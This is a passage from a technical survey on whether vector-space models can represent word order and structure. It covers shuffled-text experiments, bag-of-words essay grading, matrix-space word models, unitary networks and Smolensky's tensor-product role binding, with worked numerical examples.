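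The bag of words contributes only the words. GPT-2 reconstructs their order from its knowledge of what people usually write, so the method works when the usual order is the true one but produces the wrong sentence when the writer meant something unusual. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to restore word order, using 600,000 pairs of shuffled and original Wikipedia sentences, and tested it on 2,000 artificial sentences. For sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one noun can be the subject, it was right 94.8% of the time. For sentences like "Sam beats John", it was right 50.6% of the time, which is about chance, because shuffling removes the one bit of information carried by the order of the names.

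Chen and colleagues also estimated the redundancy of each natural sentence by comparing its probability given its shuffled words with its probability without them. The more the shuffled words raised the probability of the original sentence, the more often RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, gave the same answer for the shuffled sentence as for the original. The size of this effect is uncertain, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67 that just includes zero. The effect of shuffling also varied greatly by task. It rarely changed RoBERTa's judgment of whether a film review was favorable, but it often changed the answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage.

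### Grading essays with a bag of words

If word order is often redundant, a model that ignores it should do well on ordinary text, and there is early evidence that one did. In *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?*, Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997) had 94 undergraduates write essays of about 250 words on the human heart. Two professional readers graded each essay from 1 to 5 for the knowledge it conveyed, and the students also took a 40-point short-answer test on the same subject. The model learned word vectors from 27 encyclopedia articles and represented each essay as the average of its word vectors.

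To grade an essay, the model found the ten other essays with the closest vectors and averaged the grades readers had given them, with closer essays weighted more. It combined this average with the length of the essay's own vector, which Landauer and colleagues took as a measure of how much relevant information the essay held.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One reader and the other | .77 |
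| Model and the readers' average | .77 |
| Readers' average and the knowledge test | .70 |
| Model and the knowledge test | .81 |

This method relies on the readers, who did see the words in order. A second method mostly avoids this by comparing each essay with a section on the heart from a college textbook. Its scores correlated at .72 with the readers' average and at .77 with the knowledge test, which it still predicted better than the readers did. In another experiment with 273 psychology essays, the model's scores again matched the readers' about as closely as the readers' scores matched each other.

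The model would still give the same grade to an essay that said blood flows from the heart to the lungs and to one that used the same words to say all the blood flows the other way. It did well because students who use the right words about the heart mostly know the right facts. Landauer and colleagues recognized this possibility and suggested that, with enough effort, a reader might be able to work out all but a few of the sentences people write on a narrow subject from the scrambled words.

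Mitchell and Lapata's experiments have a similar limit, since their short phrases left little doubt about who did what. They asked people to rate how similar pairs of these phrases were, and scored each operation by how well the similarities between the vectors it produced followed the ratings.

High averages like these do not answer the objection from word order. Suppose that one clause in ten is reversible. A system that ignores order but handles every other clause perfectly would guess on the reversible ones, get half of them right, and score 95% overall. It still could not tell "Ray helped Lu" from "Lu helped Ray", which is the failure the objection concerns. Such a score shows that the test rarely needs order, which is useful to know when building a search engine.

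Averages can also hide sensitivity to word order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, trained classifiers to tell from BERT's vector for a noun whether it was a subject or an object. Averaged over all sentences, the classifiers did well at every stage of BERT's processing, because the noun alone usually indicates its role. Sentences that reverse the usual roles, like "The onion chopped the chef", showed that BERT does use word order, but only in its later stages.

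### Training on shuffled text

In 2021 and 2022 researchers debated whether language models needed word order even to learn. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence. They then trained each version further on normal text for particular tasks. For comparison, they trained another version on normal text without position embeddings, the vectors that tell the model where each word stands. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks.

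| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favorable? | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| Do two Quora questions ask the same thing? | 91.3 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| Do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |

Sinha and colleagues concluded that these models succeed mostly by learning which words occur together. However, the model trained on shuffled text kept its position embeddings, so it could still learn to use word order during further training on normal text. The version without position embeddings comes much closer to a bag of words. On the last task, which depends on word order, it scored 57.2%, about the same as a network with no pre-training (56.6%).

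Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffled training text still contained information about word order. RoBERTa splits rare words into fragments, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the splitting, so the fragments of each word stayed together and in order. Abdou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from two words' vectors which came first in the original sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the model trained on normal text, 72% for the one trained on shuffled text and 50% for the one without position embeddings. Some information about order remained even when they shuffled the fragments, because short and long sentences tend to use different words.

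On several harder tasks that depend on context, the shuffled model scored 8.1 points below the normal one on average, compared with 3.3 points on the GLUE tasks. In one kind of question, the model must work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". This requires knowing that Sid did the explaining, which English shows through word order.

Later work has mostly confirmed that order matters to these models, though not for everything they do:

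- In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), a test for recovering the grammatical links between words found 9.3% of them in the representations of Sinha and colleagues' shuffled model. It found 81.5% in BERT's.
- *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that scrambling sentences in five languages cost two multilingual models 91–98% of their accuracy at filling in missing words.
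- *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly different models represent the same sentences. The score was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase. It fell to 0.22 when one received the original words scrambled, about the same as for a mere list of words (0.21).
- *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave reasoning models written working for problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with the words shuffled. The models still answered 62–90% correctly, against 0–3% when random words replaced the originals.

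The last result measures whether a model can extract an answer from the working. That may need only the right numbers and terms, much as an essay grade may need only the right vocabulary. Restoring the original order is harder. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models tried to rebuild scrambled expressions. Of the expressions they could explain well in normal form, they rebuilt about 18% when no neighboring items had stayed together and 40% when two pairs had. Of the others, they rebuilt 5% and 13%.

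### Adding up the parts of a compound

Other experiments test addition more directly, by comparing a phrase's own vector with the sum of its parts' vectors. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "waterfall". They used BERT and embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn any piece of text into a single vector. The average cosine between the compound's vector and the sum was 0.85 for the Google and Mistral models and 0.61 for OpenAI's. BERT scored 0.89, but its vectors for unrelated compounds were also close together, so its high score is weak evidence for addition. Mistral's model scored about the same on invented compounds such as "zoodough" as on real ones.

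Multiplication, which worked best in Mitchell and Lapata's experiments, failed here, with cosines close to zero for the Google, Mistral and OpenAI models. The sign of the entries is probably the reason. Entries based on counts are never negative, so multiplying them picks out what two words share. Modern embeddings also have negative entries, and the product of two negative entries is positive, so it has the wrong sign even where the two words agree.

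Word order can still matter a lot when a compound's vector has a cosine of 0.85 with the sum of its parts' vectors. "Houseboat" and "boathouse" have the same sum, and each could have a cosine of 0.85 with it even if their cosine with each other were as low as 0.445 (2 × 0.85² − 1). The reported averages do not show how far apart such reversed pairs are. Nagar and colleagues did find that a fitted formula that transforms the first and second parts differently came closer to the compound's vector than the sum did, with cosines of 0.92 for Google's model, 0.91 for Mistral's and 0.77 for OpenAI's. Part of that gain may come from the formula's many adjustable numbers. Simply giving the two parts different weights hardly helped.

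Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested a different kind of sum on whole sentences. They took 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labeled with the concepts it mentions, such as a location and a film genre. They averaged the sentence vectors for each combination of concepts, then predicted that average by adding concept vectors fitted to the other combinations. For three models, the predictions had cosines of 0.78, 0.78 and 0.94 with the true averages, compared with 0.49, 0.49 and 0.82 when they assigned the labels at random. These results show that the models represent what a request is about by something close to addition. They don't show how the models represent who did what, because the sums combine topics, which have no order.

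Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, keep addition but make it depend on position. They worked with about 42,000 Mandarin words. For each part they first calculate an average shift, which is how much a compound's vector typically differs from the vector of its other part when this part comes first. They calculate a separate shift for when it comes second. The predicted vector for a compound of a followed by b is then

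½ × [(a + average shift of a in first place) + (b + average shift of b in second place)].

Swapping a and b leaves a + b unchanged but changes the shifts, so the two orders generally get different vectors. When Shen and Baayen tested the formula on compounds that weren't used to fit it, 17% of the predictions were closer to the right compound than to any other. The figure was 16% for an earlier model, which multiplies each part's vector by a learned matrix before adding. Both figures are low partly because the meanings of many compounds have drifted far from those of their parts. The Mandarin word for "secretary", for example, combines the characters for "secret" and "book".

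## Representing words as matrices

Someone who accepts that word order matters can still defend vector spaces by replacing addition with another operation. Matrix multiplication is the obvious candidate, because the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) generally depends on their order.

### Linear does not mean commutative

Square matrices of a given size form a vector space. A 2×2 matrix is just a list of four numbers written in two rows, so one can add two of them entry by entry or multiply one by a number, and all the axioms hold. Write (1, 1; 0, 1) for the matrix whose rows are 1, 1 and 0, 1, and let

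A = (1, 1; 0, 1) and B = (1, 0; 1, 1).

The sum of A and B is (2, 1; 1, 2) in either order. The product is a separate operation. To find an entry of AB, one takes the matching row of A and column of B, multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. The top left entry is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Doing this for every entry gives

AB = (2, 1; 1, 1) and BA = (1, 1; 1, 2).

Multiplying a vector v by a matrix M gives another vector, vM. This map is linear, meaning that it preserves sums and multiples. The product MN stands for applying M and then N. The order in which linear maps are applied often changes the result. Rotating a photograph by a quarter turn and then flipping it left to right gives a different picture from flipping it first and then rotating it.

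Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues say that vector spaces impose "linear composition" on language. Their objection about word order applies to adding word vectors, which is only one of many linear operations.

### Words as operations on a state

Rudolph and Giesbrecht (2010), in *Compositional Matrix-Space Models of Language*, give every word an n×n matrix and represent a phrase by the product of its words' matrices, in order, so a phrase's matrix is the same size as a word's. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the map f from strings to matrices satisfies f(st) = f(s)f(t) for all strings s and t. The empty string gets the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

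They motivate the model with a simplified picture in which a listener's mental state is a vector v, and hearing a word with matrix M changes it to vM. A second word with matrix N changes that to vMN, so MN is the combined effect of the two words. İrsoy and Cardie (2014), in *Modeling Compositionality with Multiplicative Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest that treating words as operations rather than points suits words like "not", whose main contribution is to change the meaning of other words.

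Adding word vectors turns out to be a special case. Take the earlier vectors dogs = (2, 1), chase = (1, 3) and cats = (1, 2). Rudolph and Giesbrecht's method turns the vector for "dogs" into the 3×3 matrix

(1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 2, 1, 1),

which is the identity matrix with the word vector written into the bottom row. Multiplying (x, y, 1) by this matrix gives (x + 2, y + 1, 1), so the matrix shifts every point by (2, 1). The product of the matrices for "dogs" and "chase" has the bottom row (3, 4, 1), which contains the sum of the two vectors. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" both give (4, 6, 1), because making the same shifts in a different order leads to the same place. Entry-by-entry multiplication is also a special case, in which each word's matrix has the word vector on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

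A matrix-space model can therefore ignore word order, preserve it, or do both at once, depending on the matrices. To combine two models, Rudolph and Giesbrecht place each word's two matrices in the upper-left and lower-right corners of a larger matrix and fill the rest with zeros. Multiplying these larger matrices gives the product from each model separately.

They also use matrices to test whether a string follows a rule, by multiplying the matrices for its symbols and checking a few numbers in the result. With 4×4 matrices they can pick out exactly the palindromes over three letters, and with 6×6 matrices, the strings of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's. They could not find matrices that pick out all strings of correctly matched parentheses, and they conjecture that matrices cannot pick out some languages of this general type.

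### Every word sequence in four numbers

The matrices A and B above have a stronger property than failing to commute. Two different strings of A's and B's never have the same product. To see why, look at what happens when one multiplies a matrix M on the left:

1. AM is M with the bottom row added to the top row. BM is M with the top row added to the bottom row.
2. No entry ever becomes negative. If a product begins with A, each entry in its top row is therefore at least as large as the entry below it. If it begins with B, each entry in the bottom row is at least as large as the one above.
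3. The two rows are never equal, because the determinant (top left times bottom right, minus top right times bottom left) is 1 for A, for B and for all their products. Equal rows would make it 0.
4. The larger row therefore reveals the first letter. Subtracting the smaller row from it removes that letter, and repeating this until only the identity matrix is left recovers the whole string.

For example, AB = (2, 1; 1, 1) has the larger row on top, so the first letter is A. Subtracting the bottom row from the top leaves (1, 0; 1, 1). Now the bottom row is larger, so the next letter is B, and subtracting the top row from it leaves the identity matrix.

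We can represent each word as a string of A's and B's, with all the strings the same length. If dogs = AA, chase = AB and cats = BA, then "dogs chase cats" has the matrix (7, 10; 2, 3) and "cats chase dogs" has (3, 8; 4, 11). Anyone with the list of codes can recover a sentence's exact words, in order, from the four numbers in its matrix. Codes can differ in length if no code is the beginning of another. But if dogs = A and cats = AA, then "dogs dogs" and "cats" have the same matrix.

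For any finite vocabulary, each word can be assigned a 2×2 matrix of whole numbers so that multiplying the matrices in order gives every string of words a different matrix. The free monoid of strings therefore fits inside a four-dimensional vector space. Adding word vectors cannot distinguish all strings, because a sum is the same in any order.

The code has no connection with meaning, however. "Dogs" and "puppies" need not have similar matrices, and "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" necessarily have different ones. Another code, which Rudolph and Giesbrecht use in a proof about what algorithms can decide, shows this clearly. In it, the words are numbered 1 to 9 and word k has the matrix (10, 0; k, 1), so the matrix of a sentence is just the sentence written as a row of digits. With dogs = 1, chase = 2 and cats = 3, "dogs chase cats" becomes (1000, 0; 123, 1), and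 the reversed sentence has 321 in place of 123.

The entries also grow with the length of the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words needs codes of 16 letters, and for a ten-word sentence an entry in the product of A's and B's can reach about 2 × 10³³. Some growth is unavoidable, because telling all ten-word sequences apart takes 157 bits, compared with 135 for bags of ten words, which ignore order.

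### Training word matrices

To get matrices that reflect meaning, researchers have to learn them from data, a problem Rudolph and Giesbrecht left open. Neural networks usually start training with small random numbers. Mai, Galke and Scherp (2019), in *CBOW Is Not All You Need*, show that this fails for products of matrices, because each multiplication makes the entries about ten times smaller and the matrix for a long sentence ends up close to zero. They instead start each word's matrix near the identity, so that at first each word changes the product very little.

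They then train the matrices much as word2vec trains vectors. The model multiplies the matrices of the words in a short window of text and uses the product to predict a missing word. Word2vec always removes the middle word, but they remove one at random because they suspect that predicting the middle word is too easy for a model that takes word order into account. The change improved scores on later tasks by 20.8% on average.

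Mai and colleagues trained 28×28 matrices on 134 million sentences of news and, for comparison, summed vectors with the same number of entries. They tested what information a simple classifier could extract from each sentence's representation. In the table, the hybrid model combines a sum and a product, each half the size. The scores are percentages, and guessing would get 50% on the word-order test.

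| Test | Sum of vectors | Product of matrices | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two neighboring words in the wrong order? | 49.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Which word does the sentence contain? | 89.5 | 72.9 | 87.6 |

The product preserves word order, which the sum loses, but it makes individual words harder to recover. The summed vectors beat the matrices on nine of 11 practical tasks, which included judging film reviews. The matrices did better at sorting questions by the kind of answer they require. The hybrid improved on the sum by 1.2% on average. Most of these tasks depend mainly on which words occur, so a model that captures order but keeps less information about the words tends to do worse.

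Another difficulty is that a 28×28 matrix for every word requires 784 parameters per word. İrsoy and Cardie reduce the number of parameters by learning a small set of shared matrices. Each word's matrix is a weighted sum of these, with the weights supplied by the word's ordinary vector. Words with similar vectors therefore have similar matrices, which gives the matrices the link with meaning that the A and B code lacks.

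### Matrices that only rotate

Rotation matrices solve the problem of growing or vanishing entries. They are orthogonal, meaning that they are square matrices of real numbers that preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Unitary matrices are the equivalent for complex numbers. The product of any number of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and the same holds for unitary matrices, so no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, however long the text is. Each of these matrices also has an inverse, so multiplying by it loses no information in exact arithmetic.

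An ordinary training step would destroy this property because it changes the entries independently. For each word, Jean-Philippe Bernardy and Shalom Lappin instead store a matrix in which every entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above it. The matrix exponential, a standard function, always turns such a matrix into an orthogonal one, so training can adjust the stored numbers freely.

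Bernardy and Lappin tested these word matrices on matching brackets in *A Neural Model for Compositional Word Embeddings and Sentence Processing* (2022). The model had to predict the type of each closing bracket in strings of 20 characters. There were five types, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The training strings had brackets nested up to three deep, and the test strings up to ten. The task is difficult because other types of bracket may come between an opening bracket and its partner. Unconstrained 50×50 matrices became steadily less accurate as the number of these distractors grew, while orthogonal matrices remained accurate and even improved.

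Bernardy and Lappin measured how far each learned matrix is from the identity by summing the squared differences between the entries of the two. The distance was about 14 to 15 for the matrix of a single bracket, but only 0.06 or 0.07 for the product of an opening bracket's matrix and its partner's. A matched pair therefore has almost no effect on the state, so the model can handle any amount of correctly closed material between two brackets.

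This solution works because different strings can have nearly the same matrix. The model gives "()" nearly the same matrix as the empty string, which helps because a closed pair doesn't affect what comes next. It must also treat ")(" the same way, since two orthogonal matrices that cancel in one order also cancel in the other. This does no harm in this test, where every string is well formed, but a model that had to reject badly formed strings would need something more.

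*Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax* (2022) compares this approach with an LSTM, an older neural network that reads text one item at a time and uses nonlinear steps to decide what to keep. On brackets, the orthogonal model had a lower worst-case error than an LSTM of the same size, although the LSTM was better at adjacent brackets. Results were weaker on a pattern from Swiss German, where a series of nouns comes before a series of verbs and the first noun goes with the first verb, the second with the second, and so on. Both models learned the training strings but made mistakes on longer ones, where the LSTM tended to do better.

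The result for real English had to be corrected. The task was to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where "cabinet" might mislead the model into choosing "is". Bernardy and Lappin first reported an error rate well under 1%, with no loss of accuracy even when 12 misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. In a later chapter, *Unitary Recurrent Networks*, they trace this result to a mistake in handling the training set. The corrected model does worse than an LSTM from 2016, and its accuracy falls as the number of misleading nouns grows.

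The matrices from this task group words by grammatical similarity. The distance between the matrices for "article" and "year" is 7.0, compared with 9.3 between "article" and "articles". Training brought together nouns that take the same verb form, because that was all the task required.

### Film reviews and news stories

*All You Need Is Non-Commutative Words* (Quispe Flores, Salvatierra and Cabrera, August 2026) applies the idea to whole documents. Each word has an 8×8 unitary matrix, specified by 64 real numbers. In one version, a learned linear map produces these numbers from the word's existing word2vec vector. The model multiplies a document's word matrices together, and a linear classifier takes the product as input. The model can also learn how far each word rotates the state, so that "excellent" can have a larger effect than "the".

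They tested it on deciding whether IMDB film reviews are favorable and on sorting AG News stories by topic. The baseline was a classifier that uses only word counts. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.25 | 87.45 |
| Matrix product, same rotation size for all words | 85.28 | 87.45 |
| Matrix product, learned rotation size for each word | 86.53 | 87.68 |

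The best model beat the bag of words by 1.28 points on IMDB and 0.23 on AG News. The model with a fixed rotation size also depends on word order, but it did no better than the bag of words. The gain appeared only when the model could give some words more weight than others, and weighting words needs no information about order. A different version, which uses the matrices to compare positions in the text, scored slightly below the bag of words on both tests.

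Both tasks can be done well from vocabulary alone, so they are poor tests of a model whose main advantage is that it preserves word order. Quispe Flores and colleagues did not report results on scrambled documents or on pairs such as "Ray helped Lu" and "Lu helped Ray", which would show whether the model uses that order. The scores show that a model with 64 numbers per word can do as well on these tasks as word counts over a large vocabulary.

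Rotations also wrap around, so a rotation of 370 degrees has the same effect as one of 10. As a result, if the words of a long text rotate the state too far, different texts become hard to tell apart. When Quispe Flores and colleagues multiplied words in groups of 16 without reducing the size of the rotations, accuracy on IMDB fell to 51.7%, close to guessing. Dividing the rotation size by 16 restored it to 85.8%.

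### Can composition be linear?

Widdows and colleagues ask whether linear algebra alone is enough for composition. They class vector addition and the multiplication of a noun's vector by an adjective's matrix as linear. Attention, the operation by which models such as BERT weigh the words of a text against each other, is nonlinear, and so are the steps that neural networks apply between layers. Networks need nonlinear steps because one linear map followed by another is just a linear map, so extra layers would otherwise add nothing.

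İrsoy and Cardie point out that in a matrix-space model, a sentence's matrix acts linearly on the state but is not a linear function of its words' matrices. Doubling the matrices of all three words in "dogs chase cats" makes the sentence's matrix, which is their product, eight times as large, whereas a linear function would only double. The sentence's matrix is linear in each word's matrix when the others are held fixed.

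Rudolph and Giesbrecht think that linear maps cannot capture everything, such as a later word settling the meaning of an earlier ambiguous one. If "river" follows "bank" in a text, the matrix for "river" can shrink the part of the state that represents financial banks, but only by the same factor in every text. They suggest adding the kind of nonlinear step that could compare the two readings and keep only the stronger one.

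İrsoy and Cardie tested models with and without nonlinearity on rating how positive or negative phrases from news articles were. A model with a separate 3×3 matrix for each word had an average error of 0.64 at best (lower is better), against 0.67 for a bag of words. A model that builds its matrices from word vectors and has a 25-dimensional state scored 0.528 without a nonlinear step and 0.515 with one. Better word matrices and a larger state thus reduced the error far more than nonlinearity did, though judging the sentiment of phrases is a fairly simple task.

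Widdows and colleagues leave the question open. They acknowledge that the most successful models use nonlinear operations, but note that these models need a lot of computation and are hard to explain, which is a reason to look for alternatives. With a purely linear model, one can multiply the matrices of the words in any phrase and inspect the result, as Bernardy and Lappin did with pairs of brackets.

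### "Old men and women" again

Matrix multiplication keeps word order but, like addition, it is associative, so it does not reflect how phrases nest inside one another. For example, "old men and women" has the same product whether "old" describes only the men or both the men and the women. According to Mai and colleagues, Socher and colleagues (2012) and Chung and Bowman (2018) make this objection to matrix-space models.

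Both papers respond by combining words along a tree. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, first groups the words. The model then combines each pair of neighboring parts with an operation that is not associative, so different trees generally give different results. Socher and colleagues give every word a vector for its own meaning and a matrix for its effect on its neighbor.

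İrsoy and Cardie compare sequential and tree-based models on film reviews with detailed sentiment ratings. Their own model, which reads the words in sequence and needs no parser, got 43.5% right. Three tree-based models got 43.2%, 44.4% and 45.7%, and the best bag-of-words model got 41.0%. Trees may therefore help a little on this task, but they make the result depend on the accuracy of the parser.

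Another reply is that a string doesn't record how its words are grouped, so a representation of strings doesn't have to either. One matrix for "old men and women" is then correct, provided it leaves both readings open. The same reply applies to sums. Rudolph and Giesbrecht briefly defend associativity along similar lines, noting that language arrives as a stream.

Bernardy and Lappin show that an associative representation can hold several readings at once. Some parsers build a chart, a table of every way to analyze every part of a string. One can combine the charts for two neighboring strings into the chart for the whole, and the result is the same wherever one splits the string. The chart for "old men and women" includes both groupings. However, charts grow with the length of the text, whereas a word model's matrices have a fixed size, so a trained 50×50 matrix may not have room for all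 the readings.

A model that represents the meaning a speaker intended must give the two readings of "old men and women" different values. A matrix product can do this if brackets count as words. The A and B code works for any finite vocabulary, including one with an opening and a closing bracket, so "(old men) and women" and "old (men and women)" would have different matrices. But speakers do not pronounce brackets, so a parser or some other part of the model would have to supply them.

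## Marking each word's position or role before adding

A defender of vector spaces can also keep addition but first mark each word with its position or role, so that the sum records who chases whom.

Marking words in this way is one answer to the binding problem, the problem of recording which pieces of information belong together. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a network with separate features for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". A red apple next to a green pear activates all four features, but so does a green apple next to a red pear, so the network's activity is the same for both scenes. This failure is usually called the superposition catastrophe. A plain sum of word vectors fails in the same way, because it contains "dogs" and "cats" but doesn't record which is the chaser.

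### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The best-known statement of the problem for language is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They criticized connectionism, which tries to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units and treats a thought as a pattern of active units. They considered the proposal that the belief that John loves Mary is a set of marked features, {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. The marks distinguish this belief from the belief that Mary loves John, but Fodor and Pylyshyn found two other faults in the proposal.

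This method can fail to distinguish sentences with two clauses. The features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" are John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, "loves" and "hates". "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has the same features, since the feature for Mary as an object doesn't record which verb she is the object of. Finer features, such as "subject of 'loves Mary'", could be added, but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences. George Miller estimated that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

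The other fault concerns what Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. A linguistic ability is systematic if being able to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to being able to understand certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". But someone who has memorized a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought is systematic too, even in animals. They bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

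If "John-subject" and "John-object" are separate primitive features, they don't explain systematicity, the fact that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Both labels contain the name "John", but the labels are only for human readers and have no effect on the network. Within the network, the two features are no more closely related to each other than either is to "has a handle", so it could easily have one and lack the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by proposing that both thoughts are built from the same parts, as sentences are, in a "language of thought".

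Besides differing, the marked vectors should therefore work for any number of clauses, and "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" should both come from one vector for "dogs".

### A matrix for each slot

The simplest way to do this is to give each role a fixed matrix and apply it to whichever word fills the role. To represent an ordered pair of vectors x and y, Wattenberg and Viégas write

r = Ax + By

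in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, where A and B are two different matrices. The formula goes back at least to Mitchell and Lapata's work of 2008.

Take the earlier vectors dogs = (2, 1), chase = (1, 3) and cats = (1, 2). Let the subject matrix leave a vector as it is, let the verb matrix reverse both signs, and let the object matrix make a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Then

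- "dogs chase cats" is (2, 1) + (−1, −3) + (−2, 1) = (−1, −1), and
- "cats chase dogs" is (1, 2) + (−1, −3) + (−1, 2) = (−1, 1).

The plain sum was (4, 6) for both.

Two numbers are too few to recover three two-dimensional words, but in a space with many dimensions we can recover them. Suppose the word vectors all have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, and that A and B are random rotations. To check whether "dogs" is the subject, we apply A to the vector for "dogs" and take the dot product with r (the sum of the products of matching entries). If "dogs" is the subject, r contains the same rotated vector, which contributes 1. The object contributes almost nothing, because B has turned it in an unrelated direction. The dot product is therefore close to 1 if "dogs" is the subject and close to 0 if it isn't, with an error that grows with the number of words in r.

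The same method can represent grouping. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest representing a tree with two fixed matrices, M₁ for the left branch and M₂ for the right. The vector for each node is M₁ times its left part plus M₂ times its right part. Leaving out "and", the two readings of "old men and women" become

- (old men) women: M₁M₁ old + M₁M₂ men + M₂ women
- old (men women): M₁ old + M₂M₁ men + M₂M₂ women

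Each word is marked with a product of matrices that records its path through the tree. Since M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ generally differ, paths with the same steps in a different order generally get different products. This also handles Fodor and Pylyshyn's two clauses. If Mary is the object in the left clause and Sally is the object in the right one, they get different products, as do the verbs, so the vector preserves which object goes with which verb. The number of matrices doesn't grow with the number of clauses.

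### Multiplying words by roles

Paul Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988) gives each role its own vector and calls the word that occupies a role its "filler". The tensor product of the filler's vector and the role's vector binds the two together. This product is a table with a row for each entry of the filler's vector and a column for each entry of the role's vector, and each cell is the product of its row's entry and its column's entry. The sum of these tables represents the whole sentence.

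Let subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), and leave the verb aside for a moment. Writing tables row by row as before, the two nouns of "dogs chase cats" give

dogs ⊗ subject = (2, 2; 1, 1) and cats ⊗ object = (1, −1; 2, −2),

which add up to (3, 1; 3, −1). For "cats chase dogs" the tables are (1, 1; 2, 2) and (2, −2; 1, −1), which add up to (3, −1; 3, 1).

To recover the subject from the first sum, take the dot product of each row with the subject vector:

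1. The top row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4.
2. The bottom row gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2.
3. Dividing by the dot product of the subject vector with itself, which is 2, gives (2, 1), the vector for "dogs".

"Cats" drops out because the subject and object vectors are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. The same steps applied to the other sentence give (1, 2), the vector for "cats".

The verb needs a third role, and a two-dimensional space has no room for one. Suppose verb = (1, 0). The table for "dogs chase cats" becomes (4, 1; 6, −1), and asking for the subject gives (2.5, 2.5), which is exactly as far from "dogs" as from "cats". With a third entry, the roles can be subject = (1, 1, 0), object = (1, −1, 0) and verb = (0, 0, 1). Then the sentence is

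(3, 1, 1; 3, −1, 3),

with "chase" in the last column, and each of the three words can be recovered exactly. The swapped sentence is (3, −1, 1; 3, 1, 3).

Smolensky shows that the fillers can be recovered exactly if each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. The vectors don't have to be at right angles. If there are too many roles for their vectors to be linearly independent, the fillers gradually blur into each other. A network that reserves a separate group of units for each role has no blurring, but it can't represent another word once the groups run out. Role vectors can also be similar to one another, so a network can apply what it learns about one role to others like it.

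Smolensky's examples of roles include a letter's position in a string and its neighbors, so that the vowel in "week" fills the role "between w and k". For sentences, the choice of roles depends on what the vectors should represent. Position tags give "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" different vectors. Tags for who did what to whom can give both sentences nearly the same vector, as a model of meaning should. In Latin, a system can assign these tags from the case endings, whatever the word order. But a system has to work out that the dog did the biting before it can apply the tag, so this method, like the brackets in a matrix product, requires analyzing the sentence first.

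### Where the order goes

Marked addition is linear and commutative, yet it distinguishes "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". Swapping the nouns in the sentence changes the items being added, from "dogs as subject" and "cats as object" to "cats as subject" and "dogs as object". The order of addition still does not matter, so the sum keeps only a bag of marked words, as the earlier proof requires.

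Position tags show exactly which assumption of that proof fails. Let P be a matrix that moves a word one position along, so that the first word of a string s stays as it is, the second gets P, the third P², and so on. If s has k words, then

f(st) = f(s) + Pᵏf(t).

When s comes before t, the words of t start k positions later, so their vectors need k more applications of P. If P leaves every vector unchanged, the result is a plain sum. If P is a quarter turn, four applications restore every vector, so the first and fifth words of a sentence can trade places without changing the sum. The powers of a useful P must therefore not repeat within the length of a text.

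### Fitting the table into one vector

The drawback of the tensor product is its size. With 300 numbers for a word and 10 for a role, each table has 3,000 cells. A word inside a relative clause needs two roles, such as object within the clause that modifies the subject, so its table has 30,000 cells. A third level of nesting increases that to 300,000.

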